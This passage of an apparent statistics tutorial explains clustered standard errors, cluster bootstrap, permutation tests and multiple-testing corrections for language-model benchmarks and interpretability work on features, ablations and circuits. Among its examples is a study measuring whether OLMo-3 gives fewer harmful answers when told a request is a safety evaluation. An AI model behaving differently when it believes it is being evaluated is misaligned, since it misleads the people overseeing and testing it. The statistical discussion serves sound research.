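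Miller then applied clustered standard errors to Anthropic's own models. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. If all the clusters in each benchmark were the same size, these increases would imply within-cluster correlations (ρ) of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on reading comprehension.

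The same method works for interpretability, with documents in place of passages and activations in place of scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of the paper, recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, which is whatever the researcher drew at random. In the 500-document example, that unit is the letter.

Miller's formula leaves out the factor G/(G − 1). This makes no practical difference with 588 passages, but in the six-document example his version gives 0.134 instead of 0.146. His intervals also rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept such intervals for benchmarks with thousands of examples but argue that they are inadequate for small, specialised benchmarks with fewer than a few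 hundred. With clustered data, that limit applies to the number of documents. The 500 letters are probably enough for a feature that fires in most of them.

### Slopes and ratios

The same steps work for regression, which a researcher might use to ask whether a feature fires more in complaints after allowing for a token's position in the letter. With one predictor x, the researcher multiplies each residual by that token's x minus the average x, and then sums within documents, squares and adds as before:

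standard error of the slope = √[sum over documents of (sum of (x − average x) × residual)²] / sum of (x − average x)²

With several predictors, the formula places a matrix of these squared sums between two copies of another matrix, so statisticians call it the sandwich formula.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, estimated the effect of minimum wages on teenage employment from 1,531,360 survey records. Treating the records as independent put the effect 5.3 standard errors from zero. Clustering by each combination of state and year, which gave 765 clusters, reduced this to 2.6. Clustering by state alone reduced it to 1.4, which isn't significant. States keep their minimum wages from one year to the next, so treating each year in a state as a separate cluster still overstated the evidence. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake by cutting long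 documents into chunks that fit the model's context window and then clustering by chunk.

Some researchers first subtract each document's average to try to remove the dependence between its tokens. This is useful when labels vary within a document. But as MacKinnon and colleagues explain, it removes all the dependence only if whatever the tokens share affects them all equally, so the standard errors usually still need clustering.

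An ablation study might report the average effect of removing a feature on the tokens where it fires. This average is a ratio with a random denominator, because the number of firings varies from document to document. To account for this, each document's residual is defined as its total effect minus the overall average times its number of firings. The standard error is the square root of the sum of squared residuals, divided by the total number of firings.

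Suppose that in the six documents, ablating the feature lowers the probability of the correct next token by a total of 0, 0, 5, 8, 16 and 7 percentage points. That is 36 points over 18 firings, or 2 points per firing. Subtracting 2 points per firing from each document's total leaves residuals of 0, 0, 3, 4, 0 and −7, whose squares sum to 74. It is safer to count four clusters than six, because two documents have no firings and contribute nothing. The correction factor is then 4/3, the standard error is 0.55 points, and the 95% t interval with three degrees of freedom runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points.

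Analysts of online experiments call this calculation the delta method. Deng, Lu and Qin (2021), in *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator*, proved that it gives exactly the same variance as the sandwich formula when each cluster falls entirely in one of two groups, as the letters do.

### Paired differences

Clustering doesn't always widen a confidence interval. Suppose the researcher removes an attention head in an earlier layer, runs the model on the same six documents, and finds that the feature now fires 0, 0, 0, 1, 6 and 5 times. The rate has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20. If the two runs are treated as 120 independent tokens, the standard error of the difference is 0.079, so the fall of 0.10 does not look statistically significant.

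But the documents that had many firings before still have many now, so subtracting one run from the other cancels this variation. Firings fall by 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 in the six documents, an average of 1. The residuals are −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 4, and the corrected standard error is 0.037, less than half the naive figure. Even with five degrees of freedom, the interval for the fall runs from 0.6 to 19.4 percentage points and excludes zero. A regression on both runs gives essentially the same answer if both runs of a document share a cluster. Giving each run its own cluster would raise the standard error to 0.184.

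Miller recommends paired differences for comparing two models on one benchmark. Anthropic reports that leading models' question scores have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. If the two sets of scores have equal variances, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by one minus the correlation, which reduces the standard error by 16% to 45%. The reduction may be larger in an ablation experiment, since the two runs use the same model and usually differ very little.

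### Three routes when documents differ in length

A researcher could also calculate the feature's firing rate in each document and analyse those rates as independent observations. Nadaf takes this approach, computing every statistic first within each prompt cluster and then across clusters. For the six documents, the standard deviation of the rates is 0.358, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 0.146 again. The two methods always agree when the documents are the same length.

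When letters differ in length, the average of the per-letter firing rates and the firing rate over all tokens estimate different quantities. Suppose half the letters have 100 tokens and a firing rate of 6%, and half have 300 tokens and a rate of 2%. The average of the per-letter rates is 4%, but the rate over all tokens is 3%, because the long letters supply three quarters of the tokens.

A third option is a mixed model, also called a multilevel model, which Baayen recommends. It estimates the overall average along with the variance between documents and the variance within them, which together define ρ. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, warn that it estimates the average over clusters, which differs from the pooled average when clusters vary in size and behaviour. More precisely, the standard version weights a document of m tokens in proportion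 to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), so tokens count equally when ρ is near zero and documents count equally when ρ is near one.

| Route | What it estimates | Result for these letters | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each document first | Rate in the average document | 4.0% | Independent documents |
| Pool tokens and cluster by document | Rate for the average token | 3.0% | Independent documents, many of them, none dominating |
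| Mixed model | A blend that depends on ρ | 3.2% if ρ is 0.002, 3.9% if ρ is 0.05 | Independent documents, equal correlation between any two tokens in a document, and shifts unrelated to length |

The blend makes it hard to rank features across a dictionary, because their estimates would measure different quantities. A comma feature with a low ρ would get something close to a per-token rate, and a French feature something close to a per-document rate. Fitting 24,576 such models is also slow. Mixed models are more useful for a few features chosen in advance, especially when the researcher wants to separate variation between documents, templates and authors. MacKinnon and colleagues think the simple version is almost certainly too simple, because a shared influence seldom affects every member of a cluster equally.

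When a label applies to whole documents, averaging over each document's tokens first is a good default because it is easy to check and makes clear that the document is the unit of analysis. Pooling tokens across documents makes more sense when the claim is about tokens, such as how often a monitoring probe would raise an alarm per million tokens.

The choice of weights can change a conclusion as well as an interval. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped similar prompts automatically and gave each group equal weight. On one set of attack prompts, the pooled success rates for two small models were 31% and 21%. Equal weighting changed them to 26% and 24%, which removed most of the gap. They estimate that ordinary analyses overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their interval for the first model,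 24% to 28%, is still much narrower than the pooled interval of 22% to 40%. Their statistical model averages over the groups in the benchmark and assumes one success rate within each group, so the interval doesn't allow for the different groups a new benchmark might contain.

### When there are too few documents

No number of clusters guarantees reliable inference. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the standard method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 or more in bad ones. Reliability depends most on how unequal the clusters are. In one of their simulations, where one cluster held half the observations, the actual false positive rate of a nominal 5% test approached 50% as the number of clusters rose to 201. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) derives a condition on cluster sizes that the standard method needs to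 work, and reports that 77% of the empirical articles in two leading economics journals in 2020 and 2021 failed it.

Interpretability researchers can make their clusters equal in size by taking only the first 200 tokens of every document, an option economists don't have when they cluster by state. This changes the population from whole documents to their openings, which is often acceptable.

Three corrections are in common use. The first is the factor G/(G − 1) with a t distribution, as in the worked example (regression software adds a small adjustment for the number of predictors). The second rescales the residuals to undo the shrinkage caused by fitting the model to the same data. The third, the cluster jackknife, leaves out each document in turn, recalculates the estimate, adds up the squared changes and multiplies by (G − 1)/G. For the six documents it also gives 0.146, but it differs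 from the first correction when documents are unequal. MacKinnon and colleagues favour the jackknife because it tends to produce fewer false positives in simulations, though it is sometimes too cautious. It also shows whether a single document is responsible for the result. They consider it more important to report the number of clusters than the number of observations, and also ask for the median and largest cluster sizes.

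Even with these corrections, the interval for a proportion can extend below 0. It can also extend above 1 for the accuracy of a probe, which is often close to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested a solution for texts nested within people. The method divides p(1 − p) by the squared clustered standard error to get the effective sample size, then multiplies this by (1.96/t)² to allow for the small number of clusters. The result replaces n in the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 1.

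For the six documents, the effective sample size is 9.8, and the second step reduces it to 5.7. The Wilson interval then runs from 8% to 68%. It is nearly as wide as the t interval, but it stays between 0% and 100%.

Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time, with a ρ of about 0.1 and roughly 30 texts per person. With 5 to 50 people, a 95% interval that ignored the nesting contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. At 20 people, adjusting only for the effective sample size raised this coverage to 93.0%, and adding the t correction raised it to 94.7%. The simulations cover one level of accuracy and one pattern of nesting, so coverage may differ for a probe that fails completely on a few unusual documents.

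Adding texts from new people narrows the interval more than adding texts from the same people. With 400 texts in total, the interval extends 4.3 points either side of the estimate if each person wrote 10, and 9.3 points if each wrote 50. For recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds, only the true cases count towards the sample, so a test set of 1,000 texts may provide just 30 usable texts, from a dozen people.

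Having few clusters is a bigger problem when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares models' answers to the same requests under different framings. One analysis used 20 items with 84 answers each. For harmful answers, which were rare, the large-sample p-value for a difference in how two models responded to the framing was 0.025. A cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole items, gave 0.18. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because the estimate had the same sign in 99.5% of the redrawn samples, and because a few samples with almost no harmful answers had distorted the bootstrap. That distortion is a good reason to doubt the bootstrap p-value, but the large-sample p-value is also doubtful because it depends on the same 20 items and the same few harmful answers. The safest conclusion is that 20 items were too few to establish whether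 the two models responded differently.

### Clustering by document and template

Sometimes observations share more than one thing. A researcher might place each of 500 letters into each of five prompt templates and record how often a feature fires. Two observations can then share a letter, a template or both. Two-way clustering calculates the variance three times and combines the results:

variance = variance clustered by document + variance clustered by template − variance clustered by each document–template combination

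The subtraction prevents double-counting of pairs that share both a document and a template. Clustering only by the document-template combination would be a serious mistake, because it would treat the same letter in two templates as two independent letters.

Suppose the letters' firing frequencies have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the templates shift the frequency with a standard deviation of 2 points. Ignoring smaller sources of noise, clustering by letter alone gives a standard error of 4/√500, or 0.18 points. This omits the variation between templates, because the five templates together add the same amount to every letter's total. That variation contributes 2/√5, or 0.89 points, so the correct standard error is 0.91 points. Adding more letters would hardly reduce it. The estimate of this standard error is also imprecise, because it relies on only five templates to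 measure how much templates vary. MacKinnon and colleagues base the degrees of freedom on the smaller number of clusters, minus one, which is four here.

Comparing complaints with other letters is easier. If both kinds go through all five templates, any shift common to both cancels, leaving only differences in how a template affects the two kinds. If each letter appears in only one template, the letters are nested inside templates and the researcher only needs to cluster by template. The combined formula occasionally produces a negative variance. Leaving out the subtraction prevents this and gives a larger, more cautious standard error.

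### Features that fire in a handful of documents

The 500 letters are enough to make clustered standard errors reliable for a comma feature, but not for every feature in the dictionary. Suppose the cat feature fires in 10 letters, and 8 of them are complaints. Treating tokens as independent puts the difference between complaints and other letters 8.5 standard errors from zero. Clustering by letter reduces this to 1.9, with a p-value of 0.055. This p-value is still too small. If complaints had nothing to do with cats, each of the 10 letters would be about equally likely to be a complaint or not, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time.

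With fewer letters the formula becomes erratic. If a feature fires equally often in four letters, all of them complaints, its estimate is 2.0 standard errors from zero and the p-value is 0.044. But for a feature unrelated to complaints, the four letters would be all complaints or all non-complaints 12.5% of the time, so 12.5% of such features would be significant at the 5% level. No feature that fires equally often in just three letters would be significant, because even a perfect split is only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

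The failure is worse when the feature is the predictor, for example when a researcher asks whether the model gives more hostile replies to letters in which a feature fires. Economists call this the problem of few treated clusters. If the feature fires in only one letter, the regression fits that letter's average exactly, so the letter's residuals sum to zero and it contributes nothing to the standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error can then be too small by a factor of five or more. Adding letters in which the feature never fires doesn't help. The jackknife reduces but doesn't remove the problem when the feature fires in a few letters, and MacKinnon and colleagues advise particular caution with six or fewer treated clusters.

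A researcher should record how many documents each feature fires in, and either test only features that meet a minimum set in advance or use a different test for those below it. A placebo test can show where the minimum should be. The researcher repeats the analysis many times, randomly assigning labels to the documents each time, and groups the features by the number of documents they fire in. The clustered standard error is unreliable for any group where the share of results significant at the 5% level is far from 5%.

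## Bootstrap and permutation tests that keep documents whole

A clustered standard error needs a formula that suits the statistic. Averages and regression slopes have convenient formulas, but ranks and the overlap between two sets of model components do not. Resampling needs no such formula because it recalculates the statistic many times on altered versions of the data. A bootstrap redraws the data to measure how much an estimate varies. A permutation test shuffles the labels to measure how large a difference appears when the labels carry no information. Both account for clustering only if the researcher redraws or shuffles whole documents.

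### The cluster bootstrap

For the 500 letters, the procedure is:

1. Draw 250 complaints at random from the 250 in the sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, and draw 250 other letters in the same way. Some letters will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Keep every token of each letter drawn.
3. Recalculate the statistic, such as the difference in a feature's firing frequency.
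4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them is the percentile interval.

The method assumes that the letters are independent draws from the population, but it makes no assumptions about the tokens inside a letter because they always stay together.

In the earlier example of six documents with 0, 0, 1, 2, 8 and 7 firings, redrawing whole documents gives a standard error of 0.133, the same as the clustered formula without its G/(G − 1) correction. Redrawing the 60 tokens one at a time gives 0.059. Nearly every token-level redraw contains tokens from all six documents, so this method doesn't measure how much the result would vary with different documents.

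The percentile interval for the six documents runs from 5% to 57%. Unlike the t interval of −8% to 68%, it contains no impossible values, but it is too narrow because it doesn't account for having so few documents. Anglin found the same problem in simulations with about 30 texts per person. With fewer than 20 people, the cluster bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true accuracy less than 90% of the time, and its coverage stayed below 95% even with 50 people.

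Anglin added an imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect classification before redrawing, which keeps the interval from collapsing when accuracy is close to 100%. Coverage with 20 people was then 91.7%. It rose to 94.7% with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws people and then redraws the texts within each person.

That improvement looks partly accidental. Each sampled person's average already contains the chance variation in their texts, so redrawing the texts counts this variation twice. In Anglin's set-up, this makes the standard error about 11% too large with 30 texts per person, which roughly offsets the missing small-sample correction. With three texts per person, it is about 22% too large, and Anglin found the hierarchical intervals too wide in that case. Redrawing individual tokens within a letter also ignores the order of neighbouring tokens.

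If the analysis involves training a probe, all copies of a repeated letter must be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, the probe will be tested on text it was trained on.

### Pairs, crossed designs and templates

When an experiment compares two conditions on the same documents, each bootstrap resample should use the same documents for both. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) does this with 2,000 resamples. For the six documents before and after the ablation, resampling them jointly gives a standard error of 0.033 for the change in firing rate, while resampling them separately for each run gives 0.168 because it ignores the pairing.

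Resampling whole clusters sometimes changes the results little. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), four language models each proposed a research idea for 200 sets of background literature, and the ideas were compared in pairs 1,200 times. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the models' intervals by 11% to 27%, but the models' ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

A crossed design requires redrawing along each dimension. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Its 6,000 answers concern only 20 secret words, and every word uses the same context prompts and question prompts. One check redraws the 20 words and keeps all 300 answers for each word drawn. A stricter check redraws words, context prompts and question prompts at the same time and keeps the answers for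 every combination of the items drawn.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used a nested bootstrap for prompts built from templates. Their prompts mention Mary once and John twice, and stop just before naming the person John gives a drink to, which should be "Mary". Early in training, the Pythia language models they tested preferred the repeated name, "John". They identified attention heads that pushed the models towards "John", and replaced those heads' outputs with their average outputs on prompts without a repeated name. They then measured how much this changed the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score.

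The researchers redrew the data 10,000 times, each time picking templates first and then prompts within those templates. The score difference improved in all four models tested, and all four intervals excluded zero, though one did so only narrowly (0.004 to 0.362). A stricter measure also required the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name. On this measure, all four intervals excluded zero when the researchers redrew prompts alone, but only two did when they redrew templates as well.

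Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow. Dahiya and Blondin point out that three of the four models had only three templates. With three templates, one redraw in 27 (3.7%) picks the lowest-scoring template all three times, which exceeds the 2.5% cut off at the lower end of the interval. If each template had enough prompts to make its average exact, the interval would run from the lowest template average to the highest. Three independent draws from a symmetric distribution all fall on the same side of its centre a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only 75% of the time.

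### The study with 20 items

The evaluation-framing study described earlier, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, shows how a bootstrap can fail when the outcome is rare. It tested whether post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, changed how OLMo-3 responds when told that a request is part of a safety evaluation.

For each of the 1,000 redraws, the analysis sampled 20 items with replacement, kept all 84 answers to each, and gave repeated items separate identifiers so that they counted as separate clusters. It then refitted the regression, subtracted the original coefficient from the new one, and divided the difference by the new standard error. The p-value was the share of redraws in which this ratio was at least as large as the original coefficient divided by its standard error.

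The p-value for refusals rose only from 0.050 to 0.062, while the one for harmful answers rose from 0.025 to 0.18. The assistant model gave only 48 harmful answers, 29 of them to a single item. A redraw of 20 items leaves out any particular item 36% of the time, so more than a third of the redraws lost most of the harmful answers. The analysis excluded the 26 redraws in which the regression could not be fitted.

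The p-value also depended on how the study used its redraws. The coefficient kept its sign in 99.5% of them, and doubling the remaining 0.5% would give a p-value of about 0.01. Taking each redraw's standard error into account gives 0.18 from the same redraws.

### Blocks for a few very long documents

The cluster bootstrap isn't much help when the data consist of one novel or a few transcripts. The block bootstrap cuts each document into stretches of consecutive tokens, samples those stretches with replacement, and joins them until the new document is as long as the original. It then recalculates the statistic as before.

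Here the blocks have to be roughly exchangeable. The text must behave similarly throughout, and the dependence between tokens must fade over a distance much shorter than a block. Suppose the correlation between two values of a feature is 0.9 for neighbouring tokens and falls by a tenth with each further token. The true variance of the average is then 19 times what independent tokens would give. For a document of 100,000 tokens, the choice of block length has these effects:

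| Block length | Number of blocks | Standard error as a share of the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | 23% |
| 10 tokens | 10,000 | 62% |
| 100 tokens | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1,000 tokens | 100 | 99.5% |

A block length of one token gives the token-level bootstrap, whose standard error is less than a quarter of the correct size. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence between tokens, but there are fewer of them, so the estimate of the standard error is noisier. A researcher can try several block lengths and look for the point where the standard error stops growing.

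The standard error may keep growing as the blocks get longer. Lubana and colleagues found that the correlation between activations changes with position in the text, which violates the assumption that the text behaves similarly throughout. Resampling blocks also can't capture the effect of anything that stays constant across a document, such as its author, so an interval computed from blocks of five novels applies only to those five novels.

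### Shuffling labels between documents

A permutation test of whether a feature is connected to complaints works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference in firing frequency between the 250 complaints and the 250 other letters.
2. Shuffle the 500 labels among the letters, so that every token in a letter receives the same new label.
3. Recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat this B times and count the shuffles whose difference is at least as large as the real one, ignoring its sign. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

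Adding the 1s counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. Without them, a test with too few shuffles could give a p-value of zero.

The labels must be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that any assignment of 250 complaint labels to the letters would have been equally likely. This fails if several letters come from the same customer, in which case the customer is the unit to shuffle. It also fails if most of the complaints date from one year and the other letters from another. In that case, the researcher can restrict the shuffling to letters from the same year.

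Token-level shuffling gives far too small a p-value for the French feature, which fires on 60% of the tokens in French letters and nowhere else. Suppose 29 of the 50 French letters happen to be complaints. The feature then fires on 1.9 percentage points more of the tokens in complaints. If it fires on exactly 60% of the tokens in every French letter, about 30% of document-level shuffles give a split at least as uneven, so p is about 0.30. Shuffling labels token by token instead splits the tokens of every French letter almost equally between the two groups. The shuffled differences have a standard deviation of only 0.15 points. The real difference is 13 times as large, and no feasible number of shuffles would produce one that size.

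In a single long document with labels on individual tokens, a researcher can shift the whole label sequence by a random distance, wrapping around at the end. This preserves the runs in both the labels and the activations. The method relies on the same assumptions as the block bootstrap.

### Shuffling inside clusters

When labels vary within clusters, researchers can shuffle the labels within each cluster. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* tests whether retrieval heads, which copy a needed fact from earlier in the text, differ from other attention heads in "utility", a measure based on the size of certain weights. It shuffles the retrieval label 10,000 times within each layer.

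In Meta's LLaMA-2, retrieval heads had utility 0.47 standard deviations higher than other heads. An ordinary t-test gave a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁶, but a permutation test that shuffled labels within layers gave 0.43. The paper attributes the gap to pseudoreplication, though confounding by layer fits the numbers better. Shuffling within layers keeps the number of retrieval heads in each layer the same, so if those heads tend to be in layers where all heads have high utility, the shuffled labels will reproduce the difference. A p-value of 0.43 for an effect of this size suggests that they did, so the layers probably confounded the comparison as well as making the standard error too small.

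The result for LLaMA-3.1 supports this reading. Its p-value was 0.9998, so nearly every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real labels, which is as unusual as a p-value near zero. Retrieval heads in LLaMA-3.1 probably have lower utility than other heads in the same layers, and the paper's layer-adjusted correlation of −0.15 is consistent with this. The test could miss this effect if it compared absolute differences without first subtracting the average difference across shuffles.

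Shuffling labels within a layer is appropriate when heads in the same layer have different labels. Shuffling them within a letter would change nothing, because all the tokens in a letter share one label.

### The cost of resolution

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). The retrieval-head paper's p-value of 0.0001 for OLMo-2 is the smallest that 10,000 shuffles can produce, so the true p-value may be much smaller.

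This limit matters when testing many features. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which for 24,576 features gives about 2 in a million. A p-value that small requires at least 491,519 shuffles, and even then a feature passes only if none of them matches its real difference. With ten times as many shuffles, a feature could pass with up to nine matches, so the decision depends less on chance.

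Shuffling often takes less computation than one would expect from these numbers, because the model runs only once. The researcher stores each feature's firing frequency in each letter, about 12 million numbers in all. Each shuffle needs about 12 million multiplications, so half a million shuffles need about six trillion, which is a small job for a graphics processor. Shuffling becomes impractical when each shuffle requires more work, such as training a probe or rerunning the model with components removed.

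More shuffles can't make up for a feature firing in too few documents. The strongest possible evidence is that every letter the feature fires in has the same label. For a feature that fires in 10 letters, this happens by chance in about one of every 500 shuffles. A feature can pass the Bonferroni threshold only if it fires in at least 20 of the 500 letters.

Paired experiments have a similar limit. If removing an attention head has no effect, the "before" and "after" labels within each document are interchangeable, so the test flips the sign of each document's change at random. In the six-document ablation, firings fell in four documents and did not change in two. All four changes have the same sign in 2 of the 16 possible sign combinations, so p is 0.125. The t interval for the same data excluded zero, but that result depends on assuming that the average change follows a bell curve, and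 four changed documents are too few to confirm this.

The 20-item study has the same problem in a separate comparison. OLMo-3's assistant version gave fewer harmful answers under evaluation framing than under deployment framing for six items, and the same number for the other 14. The study reports a p-value of 0.024 from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes by size. But six changes have 64 possible combinations of signs, and all the signs match in only two of them, so an exact version of the test can't give a p-value below 2/64, or about 0.031.

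### The largest value in each shuffle

The Westfall–Young method needs far fewer shuffles because it compares every feature with the same set of maxima. In each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to all 24,576 features and records only the largest statistic. A feature's adjusted p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is now the number of shuffles whose maximum is at least as large as that feature's real statistic. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 0.001, however many features there are.

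This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of making any false discovery. The guarantee holds only if the features with no real connection to the label are jointly unrelated to it, as well as individually. Researchers willing to accept some false discoveries often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead, but it still needs a p-value for each feature.

Using the same shuffled labels for every feature also preserves the correlations between features. If a dictionary contains many near-copies of one feature, their test statistics rise and fall together across shuffles and add little to the maximum. For 24,576 independent features, the threshold is about 4.75 standard errors. If the features instead came in groups of ten identical copies, the threshold would be about 4.26, a useful but modest gain over Bonferroni, which would still require 4.75.

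The choice of statistic matters more. The difference in firing frequency has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for the French feature and 0.16 for the comma feature. If the researcher uses raw differences, features like the French one will set the maximum in most shuffles, and a comma feature with a real difference of 1 point, about six of its standard errors, would not reach significance. Dividing each difference by its clustered standard error, recalculated in every shuffle, puts the features on a comparable scale.

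*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) applied a maximum-statistic test to a dictionary of about 32,000 features for Qwen3-1.7B. They collected 100 answers to each of 20 introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes. They averaged each feature's activation over each answer and compared introspective answers that used philosophical vocabulary with practical answers. The largest difference was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43, with 95% of the maxima between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so p is 1/201, just under 0.005.

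But they shuffled individual answers. The 100 answers to each question resemble each other and share the same question type, so the test should have shuffled the 40 questions instead. If all the answers to a question had identical activations, the differences from shuffling questions would vary about ten times as much. The maxima would then average about 14, and the upper end of their range would be about 33, slightly above the largest real difference. Real answers are less alike than that, so the largest difference is probably still significant. The case is weaker for the feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked first on a combined score, because its raw difference was only 11.87.

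### When the circuit itself changes

Some interpretability methods produce a structure instead of a number. Circuit discovery, for example, looks for a small set of connections (edges) between model components that accounts for a behaviour. A typical method scores each edge by how much the output changes when the researcher replaces the signal along it with the signal from a contrasting prompt. It averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. No standard formula gives the uncertainty of the resulting circuit, but a researcher can estimate it by resampling the prompts and repeating the whole search.

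Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times for three small language models and three standard tasks. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

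| How the prompts varied | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap redraws of one dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. A researcher who published one of them would therefore report many edges that would not appear in a circuit found from another sample.

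Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the edge scores. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. With a popular approximation, it was often larger than the mean. This variation explains only part of the instability, because averaging over 100 prompts would reduce a standard deviation of half the mean to 5% of the mean. The rest probably comes from the cut-off, where many edges have similar scores and small changes decide which ones are selected.

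Bootstrap redraws unexpectedly gave less stable circuits than new datasets. A new dataset of the same size also brings chance variation, so its circuits should differ at least as much as those from a redraw. The new datasets may have been larger, or the repeated prompts in a redraw may affect the search. Until someone explains the gap, 0.561 supports the claim that circuits are fragile better than it estimates how much they would change in a replication.

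Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. That threshold is much harder to reach with small circuits, and several of their circuits for the name-completion task had only six or seven edges. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/7, or 0.71, while two 25-edge circuits that share 24 have an index of 24/26, or 0.92. Reporting how often each edge appears across redraws would be more informative. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did something similar for features, and found that their 12 highest-ranked features stayed in the top 50 in every redraw.

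Resampling the data can't show how much the results depend on the analyst's choices. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, changing how the method combined scores and which replacement signal it used reduced the Jaccard index to 0.086.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated chance variation between samples from the effect of phrasing. To measure the chance variation, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, analysed each template separately, and compared the resulting circuits. A new scoring method, which tracks more closely how each signal changes between the contrasting prompts, gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from the leading earlier method. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method, and better methods can reduce it.

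They then found a circuit for each of 1,000 individual prompts written from different templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. A circuit averaged over both groups would mix two mechanisms, and its contents would depend on how many prompts from each group the researcher included.

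This split may not contradict the stability under paraphrasing that Méloux and colleagues found. They didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, the task where Wu and colleagues saw the split, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which hides differences between individual prompts. Wu and colleagues also saw template-dependent circuits in the other two tasks, so it is safer to treat the template as the cluster. A bootstrap that redraws prompts from a fixed set of templates can't show what would happen with a new template.

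Resampling a measure of circuit quality can also mislead. A common measure divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect and reports how far the ratio is from 1. Suppose the full model's effect is 0.50 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, while the circuit's effects are 0.46 and 0.06. The circuit is off by 0.04 on both prompts, but the measure is 0.08 on the first and 2 on the second. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores tended to come from prompts where the full model's effect was small. A few such prompts can dominate an average and make its bootstrap interval erratic. Summing the effects over all prompts before dividing avoids this.

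### Choosing between the methods

| | Clustered formula | Cluster bootstrap | Document-level permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Standard error and interval | Standard error and interval | p-value |
| Statistics | Averages, slopes and ratios | Most statistics, including medians and whole circuits, though less reliable near a cut-off | Any statistic, but only to test for no connection with the label |
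| Few documents | Needs a t correction or jackknife, and is erratic for rare features | Intervals are usually too narrow | Valid if labels are exchangeable, but can't give very small p-values |
| Computing cost | One calculation per feature | 1,000 or more recalculations | About 1,000 shuffles with the maximum statistic, or at least 491,519 with Bonferroni |

For the 500 letters, a researcher could use document-level shuffles with the maximum statistic to decide which features differ between complaints and other letters. The clustered formula then requires the least computation to put an interval around a difference, if the feature fires in enough letters. The bootstrap is most useful when no formula exists, as with circuits, where most of the computation goes into repeating the search 100 times.

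## Correcting for thousands of features

A multiple-testing correction determines which p-values in a list still count as discoveries. Before using one, a researcher has to decide which tests to include and what kind of error to limit. Either decision can change the result as much as the choice of procedure.

### Which tests belong to the family

The family should include every test the researcher would have reported if it had worked. Someone who finds nothing at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and then reports a feature at layer 8 has searched both layers, so the family includes the tests at both. It also includes tests on a second dictionary, tests with another way of labelling the letters, and any analysis the researcher abandoned because early results looked unpromising.

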